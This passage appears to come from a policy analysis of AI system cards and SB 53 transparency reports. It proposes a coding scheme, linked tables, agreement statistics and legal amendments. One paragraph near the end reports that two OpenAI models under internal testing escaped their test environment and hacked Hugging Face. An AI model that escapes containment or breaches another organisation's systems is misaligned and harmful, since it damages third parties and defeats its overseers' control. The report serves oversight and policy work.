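Developers have legitimate security concerns about outside testing. As its models have become more capable, Anthropic has tightened its rules and now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on. This reduces the risk that someone could use a tester's account to access an unprotected model, but it can also change what the tester measures. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, the filters redirected so many requests that the older Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses recorded for Fable 5.1.

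The test was still useful because customers would experience the same redirection. But a record that Gray Swan "tested Fable 5.1" would be misleading unless it included the access conditions. Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks, but a much weaker reason to withhold a tester's name, hours or level of access. For example, Anthropic published Trajectory Labs' hours and number of requests without giving readers a usable exploit.

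Confidentiality can protect the evaluator as well as the developer. Andon Labs briefly shared transcripts of Opus 4.6 with Anthropic on the condition that it use them only to diagnose newly discovered bad behaviour. This condition makes sense because Andon Labs' test would lose value if developers could train on it. METR also used one source in September that it could not disclose.

Confidentiality agreements with evaluators may prevent a developer from describing a result, but they rarely need to cover the fact that an evaluation took place. The Act does not list a promise to an evaluator as a ground for redaction, though a developer can avoid needing a redaction by leaving the evaluation out of its summary.

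Short release schedules better explain missing results, because outsiders may still be working when the report is due. METR called its ten-day assessment of Mythos 5.1 "preliminary". FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* dates METR's review of Anthropic's safety assessment for Opus 4.6 to 12 March. That was weeks after the model's release, so no release-day document could have included the review's conclusions.

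A developer can still state on release day that an evaluation is under way and add the result later. It also has some control over the schedule, since giving a model to evaluators does not count as deployment under SB 53. Time pressure does not explain why a report would omit whether the developer paid the evaluators, because the developer knows this from the start.

### Institutions that change their names

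Even a complete list of evaluators can appear to change over time when an organisation has only changed its name. In its September card, Anthropic refers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later, Anthropic wrote on its hub that the centre was "now called" the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Software that counted distinct names would record one evaluator leaving and another arriving.

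Matching similar abbreviations would create the opposite error, because several unrelated organisations have almost the same one.

| Names in the documents | Organisation |
|---|---|
| CAISI, CAISSI | The US government's testing centre, before and after its change of name |
| CAISS | Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety in Norway, which reviewed the Fable 5 card |
| CAIS | The Center for AI Safety, which contributed to a virology test |
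| UK AI Security Institute, UK AI Safety Institute | The UK government's testing institute, under its current and former names |

The simplest solution is to give each organisation a permanent code and keep the printed name in a separate column. CAISI and CAISSI would share a code, while CAISS and CAIS would each have their own. The printed name is useful because a centre can change its mission when it changes its name, and a researcher may later want to check whether its tests changed too.

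A rule based on dates would not be enough, because people keep using old names. Simula referred to the UK AI Safety Institute in its summary of the Fable 5 review, more than a year after the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

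## How could an assessor turn the reports into a dataset?

Two coders following written rules could turn the reports into a dataset, with a third person to settle their disagreements. They would save each document on the day it appears, copy its contents into linked tables and then decide which numbers can go on the same chart.

### Four linked tables

A spreadsheet with one row per report could not handle shared cards such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Four tables keep the model and its products apart:

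| Table | One row for each | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Set of trained weights | Developer, identifier, predecessor |
| Releases | Product that outsiders can use | Name, model, release date, safeguards, who has access, reason for the report |
| Documents | Version of a file | Publication and download dates, hash, framework version |
| Results | Score or threshold finding | Release tested, document version, test name and version, settings, score and uncertainty, finding and its basis, third-party role |

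The team also needs a short list that pairs documents with releases, because one card can cover two products and one product can have several documents.

*EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised evaluation reports, gives another reason to link tables. Documentation organised by benchmark makes it hard to see all of one model's results, and documentation about a service can mix evidence about the model with facts about the product around it. Linked tables let a reader sort the same results by model, product or test.

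An AI company's own name for a model is a useful identifier. For example, software developers use "claude-opus-5-5" to request that model. The team should also assign its own permanent codes, because the company can reuse an existing name for a new version.

Each result should refer to a release rather than a model, because safeguards can change which model does the work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on FrontierBench, its filters flagged 42% of requests, affecting 26% of attempts, and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score of 33.7% therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* describes a similar arrangement, in which Opus 4.8 took over blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 took over blocked biology tasks. On AutomationBench, however, the software company Zapier tested Opus 5.5 without a substitute, so every blocked task counted as a failure. The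 settings field has to record how blocked tasks were handled.

Every edited version of a document gets its own row in the dataset. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who copied those figures on the first day would have attached the results to the wrong product. Anthropic also edited its Opus 4.6 card on 6, 10 and 17 February, and one edit changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%.

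The dataset needs two fields for the framework version, one for the version in force on the release date and one for the version the developer applied. Anthropic revised its compliance framework on the same day it published its Opus 5 card, so the date alone may not show which version it applied. If a developer doesn't identify the version it applied, the assessor enters "not stated" in the second field.

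The reason a developer published a report is often unclear too. By July, Anthropic had added a paragraph to its cards naming California's Act, but it refers only to "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes", without stating whether the model in the card is one of them. The team should enter "new model" or "modified version" only if the developer gives that reason, and put its own guess in a separate column.

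An assessor can record the basis for each threshold finding as "tested", "inferred" or both. A third value, "precautionary", covers cases where the developer treats a model as having reached a threshold because the developer cannot rule this out.

### Four codes for missing information

An empty cell could mean almost anything, so the coders should always enter a value or one of four codes.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
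|---|---|---|
| Not tested | The developer states that nobody ran the test | Anthropic notes that three other companies' models did not take the computer-use part of a prompt-injection benchmark |
| Tested but not reported | The developer states that a test took place but gives no result, or only a direction | Anthropic's hub puts Haiku 5.5 "well below" Opus 5.5 on its capability index, without a number |
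| Redacted | The developer marks that it has removed something | The file name of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report identifies it as a redacted version |
| Not stated | None of the other codes applies | Anthropic's July table has a dash for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 |

Coders should use "not stated" as the default and never change it to "not tested". For example, Fable 5 had a dash in place of an ARC-AGI-1 score in July, but Anthropic later published one.

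Coders first code each document separately. They can give a release an overall code after searching all its documents, since a score missing from a summary page may be in the system card. If a later document supplies the missing information, they should add a new dated entry and keep the old one.

Keeping the codes separate also lets an assessor calculate upper and lower bounds. Suppose developers report running a test for six of ten releases, state that they did not run it for one, and say nothing about it for the other three. The share tested is between 60% and 90%. Dropping the three releases with no information would give 86%, and counting them as untested would give 60%, but either figure alone would seem more precise than the evidence allows.

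Changes in the codes can show when a company stops disclosing something. Simula's researchers compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and found that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about training data contaminated with material from the tests. In the dataset, the fields for those details would change from a value to "not stated", and a simple search would find them.

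### Marking a series break

Coders should mark a break whenever a developer changes something that could move the score of an unchanged model. Anthropic's cards contain several kinds.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | ArXivMath used 71 problems from March and April in the May card, and 49 from June in the July card |
| Scoring | From July, ProgramBench counted only the hidden tests that the original program passes |
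| Settings | In May, Anthropic ran DeepSearchQA without summarising earlier text to save space, and older models scored slightly lower than in previous cards |
| Safeguards | Zapier counted blocked tasks as failures for Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench |
| Threshold wording | Anthropic redefined CB-2 on 26 May |

If the wording of a threshold changes, findings from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, so the coders should mark a break in the findings but not in the raw scores. If they can't tell whether a setting changed, they should mark a provisional break and remove it if the developer confirms that the setting stayed the same.

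Even small changes matter when comparing reports. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 79–88% in its own card, depending on how long it worked, and 80–90% in the July card. Anthropic used a near-final version of the model for the first result, so either the scoring or the version could explain the difference.

A trend line may cross a break in three situations. In the simplest, someone has rerun the older model under the new conditions. In May, for example, Anthropic changed its list of blocked websites and two other settings for BrowseComp, then reran its earlier models. The chart should replace the old scores with the rerun ones. In the second, at least two models were run on both versions of a test and their scores moved consistently, so the assessor can estimate a link between the versions using log-odds. In the third, a line of threshold findings can cross a change of wording if the developer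 reassesses the older models under the new definition. In all other cases the line should have a gap.

Even on an unbroken series, chance can produce a difference. If both scores have standard errors, a rough test is whether they differ by more than

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and up to 2 points for other Claude models. Using 2 points for the other model, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is 6.4 points, so a smaller gap does not establish that one model is better. This calculation treats the scores as independent. Since both models attempt the same tasks, an assessor could compare them more precisely if the developer published results for each task.

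### Coding everything twice

Two coders should work from the same saved files without seeing each other's entries. Copying scores mostly requires accuracy, so checking a sample may be enough. Both coders should code every threshold finding, its basis and the role of third parties, because these require judgement.

The percentage of entries on which they agree can be misleading if one answer is very common. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

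α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify 50 findings as "tested" or "inferred". They agree on "tested" for 44 and "inferred" for 2, and disagree on 4, so their observed disagreement is 4/50, or 8%. Of their 100 entries, 92 are "tested" and 8 are "inferred", so chance would produce disagreement about 14.9% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.149, or 0.46. It is this low, despite 92% agreement overall, because the coders agreed on only 2 of the 6 findings that either of them classified as "inferred".

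In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, fresh copies of a language model re-coded 249 disputed entries. They agreed with the existing codes on whether a change was material 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43. A team should publish both percent agreement and alpha for each field. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions, and a field below 0.667 needs clearer rules or fewer categories.

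### Letting a language model go first

A language model can do the first pass cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, so most of the cost of a good dataset will be the time people spend checking it.

The assessor should first check that every entry has a supporting quotation and that the quotation appears in the saved file. Zhu ran 2,130 such checks by computer. They catch invented text, but a model's entry can still misinterpret an accurate quotation, and the model can omit results. People should therefore read some complete sections without seeing the model's entries and list everything that belongs in the dataset.

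Running the model again can miss errors that every run repeats. Three runs in Zhu's study agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.86 on whether a company had disclosed a change, but they agreed with Zhu's decisions at only 0.69 to 0.71. All three runs had applied the category for vague disclosures much more widely than Zhu did, and in the same way.

Spot checks of entries that seem uncontroversial need a large enough sample. Zhu checked 45 of 466 such entries and changed one. If those 45 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share needing a change is 0.4% to 11.6%, so as many as 54 of the 466 might have needed one. The team should decide beforehand what error rate it can accept and choose the sample size accordingly.

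The assessor should also recalculate the main results using each coder's entries separately. In Zhu's earlier coding, itemised changelogs appeared to disclose more than prose announcements (p = 0.041 on one test). After Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the p-value rose to 0.10, and Zhu reported that the difference was not established. Using a model from a company outside the dataset for at least one coding pass would avoid the conflict of interest in Zhu's use of Claude.

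### Three Anthropic cards as data

Anthropic's cards of 28 May, 24 July and 1 September 2026 cover three models and four releases. The table gives some of their entries but omits download dates and hashes.

| Field | May card | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 |
| Predecessor | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | The model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
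| Known edits | 3 June | None | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy in force | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Compliance framework in force | 2 March version | 24 July version, issued the same day | 24 July version |
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as reached | Treated as reached | Judged to be reached |
| New weapons (CB-2) | Below | Below | Below, with some uncertainty |
| Basis for CB-2 | Automated tests, comparison with Mythos Preview | Automated tests, comparison with Mythos 5 | Automated tests, work with human experts |
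| Outside bodies that ran tests (examples) | UK AISI, Andon Labs | UK AISI | METR, Gray Swan |

The CB-1 row shows why the coders should keep the developer's wording. In July, Anthropic wrote that it treated Opus 5 as having these capabilities, which is a precaution, but in the September summary it wrote that it judged the model to have them. Entering "reached" for both would remove that difference from the dataset.

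The next step is to count how many scores continue from one card to the next. The summary table in the May card has 20 rows of scores, counting tests with and without tools separately.

| Scores in May | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal (3) | Same stated settings | Still in card |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (1) | Same stated settings | Still in card |
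| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (1) | Different model checks for leaked answers | Restricted web tool |
| BrowseComp (1) | Effort setting unclear | Not in card |
| AutomationBench (1) | Opus 4.8's score changed from 15.5% to 17.0% | Opus 5's score changed from 26.0% to 26.9% |
| GDPval-AA (1) | Version 2 | Version 2, with revised ratings |
| OSWorld-Verified (1) | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld 2.0, August tasks |
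| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (1) | FrontierBench 0.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (2) | Only outside the summary table | Not in card |
| GPQA Diamond, Finance Agent, and two scores each for ChartQAPro, ScreenSpot-Pro and GraphWalks (8) | Not in card | Not in card |

Seven of the 20 scores (35%) have a match in the July summary with the same test name and version. Only four (20%) clearly have the same settings as well. Including the two tests that Anthropic moved out of the summary would raise the count of four to six at most.

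For the step from July to September, the share is at most 11 of 17, or 65%. Two of the 17 scores in the July summary are missing from the September card, and four others come from changed tests, tools or ratings. The share probably improved because Anthropic had replaced many of its tests in July and had less reason to do so again five weeks later.

At most four of the original 20 scores continue from May to September without a break. Anthropic noted in May that outsiders cannot reproduce one of them, Humanity's Last Exam without tools, through its public service because some questions take longer than the one-hour limit. Simula's researchers found that several of the strongest results in the June card were also hard for outsiders to reproduce. The dataset should therefore record whether outsiders can repeat each test.

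These entries are enough to judge some statements that a reader might want to make about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Statement | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 69.2% to 79.2% | Yes | Same stated settings |
| The score for computer use rose from 55.7% to 70.6% | Yes | Both scores are from OSWorld 2.0 in the July card |
| The score for computer use fell from 83.4% to 70.6% | No | The first score is from OSWorld-Verified |
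| The rating for professional work fell from 1890 to 1861 | No | On version 2 of GDPval-AA, Opus 4.8 has a rating of 1593 |
| The score in research mathematics rose from 71.8% to 90.8% | No | The models answered different questions |
| The ability to help make new weapons did not grow | No | Both models are below CB-2, but abilities can grow a great deal below a threshold |

Comparable professional-work ratings rose by 268 points, but a reader who didn't check whether the ratings were comparable would report a fall of 29 points.

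Some allowed statements have stronger evidence than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems, the score rose from 84.4% to 89.5%. Treating the two models' results as independent samples gives a rough margin of error of 5.4 points, slightly more than the gain of 5.1. That estimate is cautious because both models attempted the same problems. Even so, the evidence of progress is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where the gain was twice as large.

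The May card adds a third data point for SWE-bench Pro, a score of 64.3% for Opus 4.7, so the Opus series runs from 64.3% to 69.2% to 79.2% in about three months. Scores on this test rose with each release, but results from one company's models on one test don't support a forecast or a claim about AI in general. The September card adds no further Opus model, and including Mythos 5.1 in the series would mix progress over time with the difference between two product lines.

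### Use in a yearly assessment

An assessor who writes once a year may describe models that are obsolete by publication. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026. If an assessor had stopped collecting evidence on 30 June, the newest model covered would have been Opus 4.8, which had two successors by the end of September.

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, faces this problem. Its team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. It has also relied for important findings on release documents, in which developers describe their own tests and decisions. For example, the February 2026 edition used them to report that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would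 help novices make biological weapons.

This is a sensible use of the documents, because a developer is the best source on why it added a safeguard. But the finding is easy to misread as evidence that the models had the ability. In the dataset, the experts would label its basis "precautionary", and they could count such cases separately from those in which tests showed that a model had reached a threshold. They could also check whether a year-on-year increase came from more capable models, more companies publishing or a new definition.

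For each edition, the team should freeze a numbered copy of the dataset on a fixed date and publish that date with the findings. The assessor can then write about how ability changed over the year, using individual models as evidence. A sentence such as "the best score on this test rose by 15 points between April and July" stays true after a company replaces the models, but "the most capable model scores 79%" may be false within weeks.

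The same test will rarely stay in use for a whole year, so the assessor should base the yearly account on comparisons within single documents. The May card compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, and the July card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. Each comparison is sound even where the two cards use different tests. An assessor could report that each model beat its predecessor at computer use, without adding the gains together or plotting the scores as a single trend.

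Between editions, the coders would add each new release as it appears and flag any published statement it affects. This year's charts should use the latest revision of every score, but the coders should also keep the value that was available for last year's assessment, so readers can judge whether that assessment was reasonable given what its writers knew.

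## Which changes to the rules would make the record more consistent?

If a developer never published a detail, coders can only mark it as missing from the series. Lawmakers can require developers to publish such details, and in 2025 California's legislators considered requiring several of those that are now missing.

### What the Legislature removed in 2025

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July, sets out amendments that Senator Wiener had accepted. The committee's September analysis describes the much shorter list of duties that became law.

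| Subject | July 2025 amendments | September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did about it | In the framework only |
| Decision to release | Reasoning, process and limits of the assessments | No separate item |
| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, constraints on their work or on disclosure | Extent of involvement |
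| Repeatability | Framework states how far outsiders can reproduce the assessments | No such item |
| Internal use | Public assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Basic items, such as release date and languages | None | Seven |
| Changed models | Developer explains when a model is "substantially modified" | Same |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The July text would have most improved disclosures about third parties. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic does not state how most of its outside testers were paid or chosen, and the July text would have required it to disclose whether each contractor was independent. The threshold item would have given researchers an entry to record for every model, although developers would still have written the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would also have made those entries inconsistent.

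The July version would also have counted a model's first crossing of a threshold as an incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. These reports would have shown when each company first reached each threshold, but the public would have seen only anonymised annual totals.

The committee attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, opponents had complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. But lobbying doesn't explain why "substantially modified" is vague, because the July text also left developers to define that phrase. Restoring the July text would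 therefore fix the reports' risk sections but wouldn't settle which models need a report.

### What California can do now

The Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom's office (2025) said the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law", but the Act requires recommendations on only three definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could still raise the term "substantially modified", since the definition of a frontier model already counts the compute used for later modifications. Any change would need a new law. The bill's July text would have let the Attorney General use regulations to redefine which developers it covered, but the Legislature removed that power.

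The Attorney General can enforce the existing duties, but there is little public record of enforcement. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In a more serious case in July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any of the law's disclosure rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

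On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. These changes would address the July incident but would do little to improve the transparency reports, which cover models at release.

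The legislative session ended ten days later. On 27 October an Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the Legislature returned, as Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on AI safety, but he leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any amendments.

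*Trust but Verify*, the November report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that early implementation choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of those choices, how detailed the frontier AI frameworks should be, matters a great deal for the record because each framework contains the developer's rule for modified models. The report also urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Its contributors know the law well, but some now have a stake in it. Since finishing their work, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the Act, and another has joined Anthropic.

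### A common test for "substantially modified"

A shared rule would make the number of reports meaningful and stop a developer from releasing a long run of small updates without reporting. The most important part of the rule would be which earlier model a new one is compared with. In the earlier invented example, a company's four main releases scored 40, 48, 55 and 70 on a cyberattack test. Suppose the rule required a report after a gain of 10 points. If the company compared each model with the one before it, it would report on neither update, because they gained only 8 and 7 points. If it compared each model with the last one it had reported on, it would have to report on the second update, which scored 15 points above the first model.

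The Act could base the trigger for a new report on a comparison with the last reported version, and let each developer name its tests and margins in its framework. A score on one named test would be a poor trigger because the test would eventually become too easy. The Act could also add a time limit, as the EU's code does for the most capable models, so that a model in continuous development gets a new report at least every six months.

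The main drawback is that a developer would have to run at least its automated tests on every update to find out whether that update needed a report. Most of this work would fall to companies that update their models often. A broad rule could also produce many nearly identical reports, which would make the important ones harder to find.

Industry might not oppose every version of this change. According to WilmerHale, the business group CalChamber objected that "undefined standards" in another 2026 bill, on automated decisions about workers, would create compliance problems. "Substantially modified" is also undefined, but developers may prefer to keep it that way because they can interpret it themselves rather than have a regulator do so.

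### A minimum template

A template could specify a report's contents without prescribing tests. The fields below would fill most of the gaps in the published reports.

| Field | What it would let a reader do |
|---|---|
| Reason for the report: new model or modified version | Count releases of the same kind |
| Framework version, with the wording of each threshold | Find changes in definitions |
| Finding for each threshold: reached, not reached or not ruled out | Separate evidence from precaution |
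| Basis for the finding: tested or inferred from another model | Avoid counting one assessment several times |
| Name, version and settings of each test, and the exact model tested | Decide which scores are comparable |
| Outside evaluators' role, access, payment and constraints | Compare involvement between releases |

These fields would take little work to complete, because developers already know the answers on release day. Under their existing right to redact, developers could withhold any test settings that would help an attacker.

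Fixed formats age badly, as their critics say. AEI makes this argument in favor of transparency over detailed rules, and some supporters of tougher oversight agree. During the debate on a 2026 bill, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). This can happen quickly. If California had required the coding test SWE-bench Verified in 2025, developers would still be reporting it after Claude Opus 5 scored 96%, when the test could no longer distinguish the best models. Requiring a test would also give developers a reason to train for it.

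A form can also encourage companies to do the minimum. A company that now publishes a 300-page system card might fill in two pages and stop, and its lawyers could point out that it had supplied everything the state asked for. The present rules don't prevent this either. Anthropic dropped four headings from its summary tables in September 2026, when no official form existed. A short cover sheet that refers to the full card would be a sensible compromise, since it would add to the longer document without replacing it.

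The contents of the form should be easier to change than the Act. A state body could publish the form, review it every year and date each revision. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, directs the state to convene working groups on AI safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. A working group could draft a reporting template for companies to try before the Legislature decides whether to require it.

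Some people who want the law to stay limited also have reason to want better reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the usefulness of these reports will show whether SB 53 has worked.

### A public register with model identifiers

A register would list every covered release with a permanent identifier, its release date, its predecessor and a link to its report. Researchers could then see which reports were missing. They could also match a company's results to an outside test of the same model, even if the company later reused the model's name.

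The register should record whether the developer considers the report legally required. Outsiders usually can't tell, and a yes or no would settle the question without revealing how much compute the company used. Companies might still object, because marking a model as covered would make it harder to argue later that the law didn't apply.

The register would take little work to run, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together documented about three models a month in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential filings from large developers and could run the register, provided it kept the public entries separate from those filings.

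AB 1405, signed alongside SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. It will not list the models they check. A similar registry of models would need its own legislation, and neither the July nor the September version of SB 53 included one.

### A duty to list changes to reports

Developers must already publish a justification when they materially change a framework. The Legislature could extend this requirement to transparency reports by requiring a dated list of material edits that shows the old and new wording and links to the original file. Zhu's study suggests that the list should identify each change specifically, since companies' general accounts of framework revisions left most material changes unclear.

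This is probably the easiest of the changes. Anthropic already keeps changelogs for many of its cards, so it would mainly have to keep the earlier files online. Google would have to do more, because its index gives a single date for "published or updated".

The duty to log changes could discourage corrections if companies feared that each entry would be evidence of a misleading statement. The Act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk, and the Legislature could also state that correcting an error is not an admission of a violation. It should also exempt changes to typography and layout, because readers might otherwise have to search through hundreds of spacing changes to find one corrected score.

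### A duty to re-test the previous model

Re-testing would give researchers the overlap they need when a developer replaces or changes a test. It would do more than any other rule change to connect capability scores over time, but it would also cost developers the most.

The duty to test older models could be limited to automated tests that have changed since the last report. Suppose a developer runs 20 automated tests on each new model and has replaced four of them. Running two older models on the four new tests would add eight runs to the 20 it had planned, an increase of 40%. Using one older model would add only four runs, but researchers could not check whether the old and new tests measure ability on the same scale.

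Exercises with human experts should be exempt. Asking biologists to repeat weeks of work with an obsolete model would take them away from testing the new one, and they would remember what they had learned the first time. The law would also need exceptions for models that a developer can no longer run safely and for tests whose grader no longer exists.

Anthropic re-tests older models often enough to show that the practice is feasible, but it chooses which tests to repeat. A legal duty to re-test would remove some of that choice. A weaker alternative is the July 2025 requirement for frameworks to state how far outsiders can reproduce an assessment. If outsiders could run the old and new tests themselves, they would depend less on the developer to link the results, though this would not be possible for private tests or withdrawn models.

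Smaller developers would have the strongest case against the duty. Limiting it to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold would remove most of that objection, and these companies already produce nearly all the risk findings in the record.

### Outside verification

Under the July 2025 text, auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to assess compliance. The second check could have helped make the record more consistent, because an auditor could have objected to a protocol with no usable rule for modified models.

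Business groups have opposed audit requirements mainly on practical grounds. CalChamber, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures and too few resources, according to the committee's analysis of SB 813. They wanted certified auditors with professional duties and clear standards. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to provide for these but do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. CalChamber also doubted that the seven-member commission proposed in the July 2026 version of SB 813 could cover every field in which people use AI. The signed law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge.

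In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger rule, under which developers would regularly give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and system cards. The evaluator would publish a review covering the evidence, the redactions and any disagreement with the main conclusions. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's work in a similar way, so the rule would probably burden Anthropic less than it would burden competitors that have not commissioned such reviews.

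Verification improves accuracy more than consistency. An auditor could confirm a company's reported scores of 84% on one test in June and 42% on that test's successor in September, but the two scores would still not be comparable. Audits would improve consistency most if the law required auditors to check the fields that connect reports, such as the model version tested, the framework version and the list of changes.

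### New York, Illinois and Congress

Illinois's act closely follows California's. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and the same phrase, "substantially modified", to trigger release reports, so a developer could probably publish one system card for both states. However, the states have no common definition of that phrase, and their authorities could interpret it differently.

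Illinois adds an annual compliance audit. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law, the evidence reviewed and the method used, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. The summaries create a second series of documents, one per company per year. The audits could also improve the transparency reports, because an auditor would have to examine how a company identifies modified models to decide whether it published every report it owed. Illinois may therefore produce the first outside judgements on what counts as a modified model, which California left undefined.

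New York's original bill differed more from California's law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required safety protocols and 72-hour incident reporting, but no report for each released model. Senator Wiener's office says New York's law built on SB 53, so the two states are more likely to accept the same document than to require separate formats.

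Laws in other states could make the series less uniform. According to Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, whatever its training compute. The bill could add useful models that SB 53 misses, but researchers would have to record which law required each report. Reason Foundation recommends that states align their definitions with the same national and international standards. Shared standards would also suit the template and the identifiers.

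Congress could set a single national standard or end the state reports. Transformer reported that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had stalled by August 2025, and SB 53 remains in force as of December 2026. The federal government has still "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In late September 2026, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation.

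The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would have large developers hire a federally licensed organisation twice a year to verify their compliance. A federal centre would develop voluntary standards for evaluating the security of AI systems. The centre could also maintain a national template and register, which would serve researchers better than separate state versions. But if Congress overrode SB 53 without requiring similar reports, companies could decide for themselves whether to publish a system card, as they did before 2026.
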